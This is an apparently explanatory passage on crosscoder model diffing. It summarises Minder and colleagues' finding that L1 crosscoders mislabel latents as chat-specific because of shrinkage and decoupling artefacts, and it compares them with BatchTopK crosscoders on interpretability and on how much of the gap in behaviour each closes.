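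Most of the 3,176 latents failed the check, whereas most of the apparently chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues had to choose cutoffs for passing, but when they compared the 3,176 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest Δ, the BatchTopK set had more genuine chat-specific latents at every cutoff they tried. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models that other groups had further trained for reasoning and medical knowledge.

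They also tested whether Δ identifies latents that matter for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions differed from the chat model's own. For BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than those with the lowest.

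Overall, the L1 crosscoder had learned as much about the chat model as the BatchTopK one. When Minder and colleagues used all the latents, both closed 78% of the gap on the first few tokens and 59% over whole responses. Ranking the L1 latents by the check instead of by Δ also identified the important ones nearly as well as in BatchTopK. The column lengths were therefore unreliable, because shrinkage and decoupling had distorted them.

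Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. The artefacts may also help to explain this. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the artefacts had clearly lower automated interpretability scores, while the least affected scored about as well as BatchTopK latents.

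Even with BatchTopK, decoder lengths need careful interpretation. The chat model's activation vectors are longer than the base model's, which shifts Δ for shared latents above 0.5. A crosscoder also doesn't distinguish concepts the chat model learned during fine-tuning from existing ones it now uses on different inputs. Minder and colleagues tested only middle layers of small models, so the size of these effects elsewhere is uncertain.
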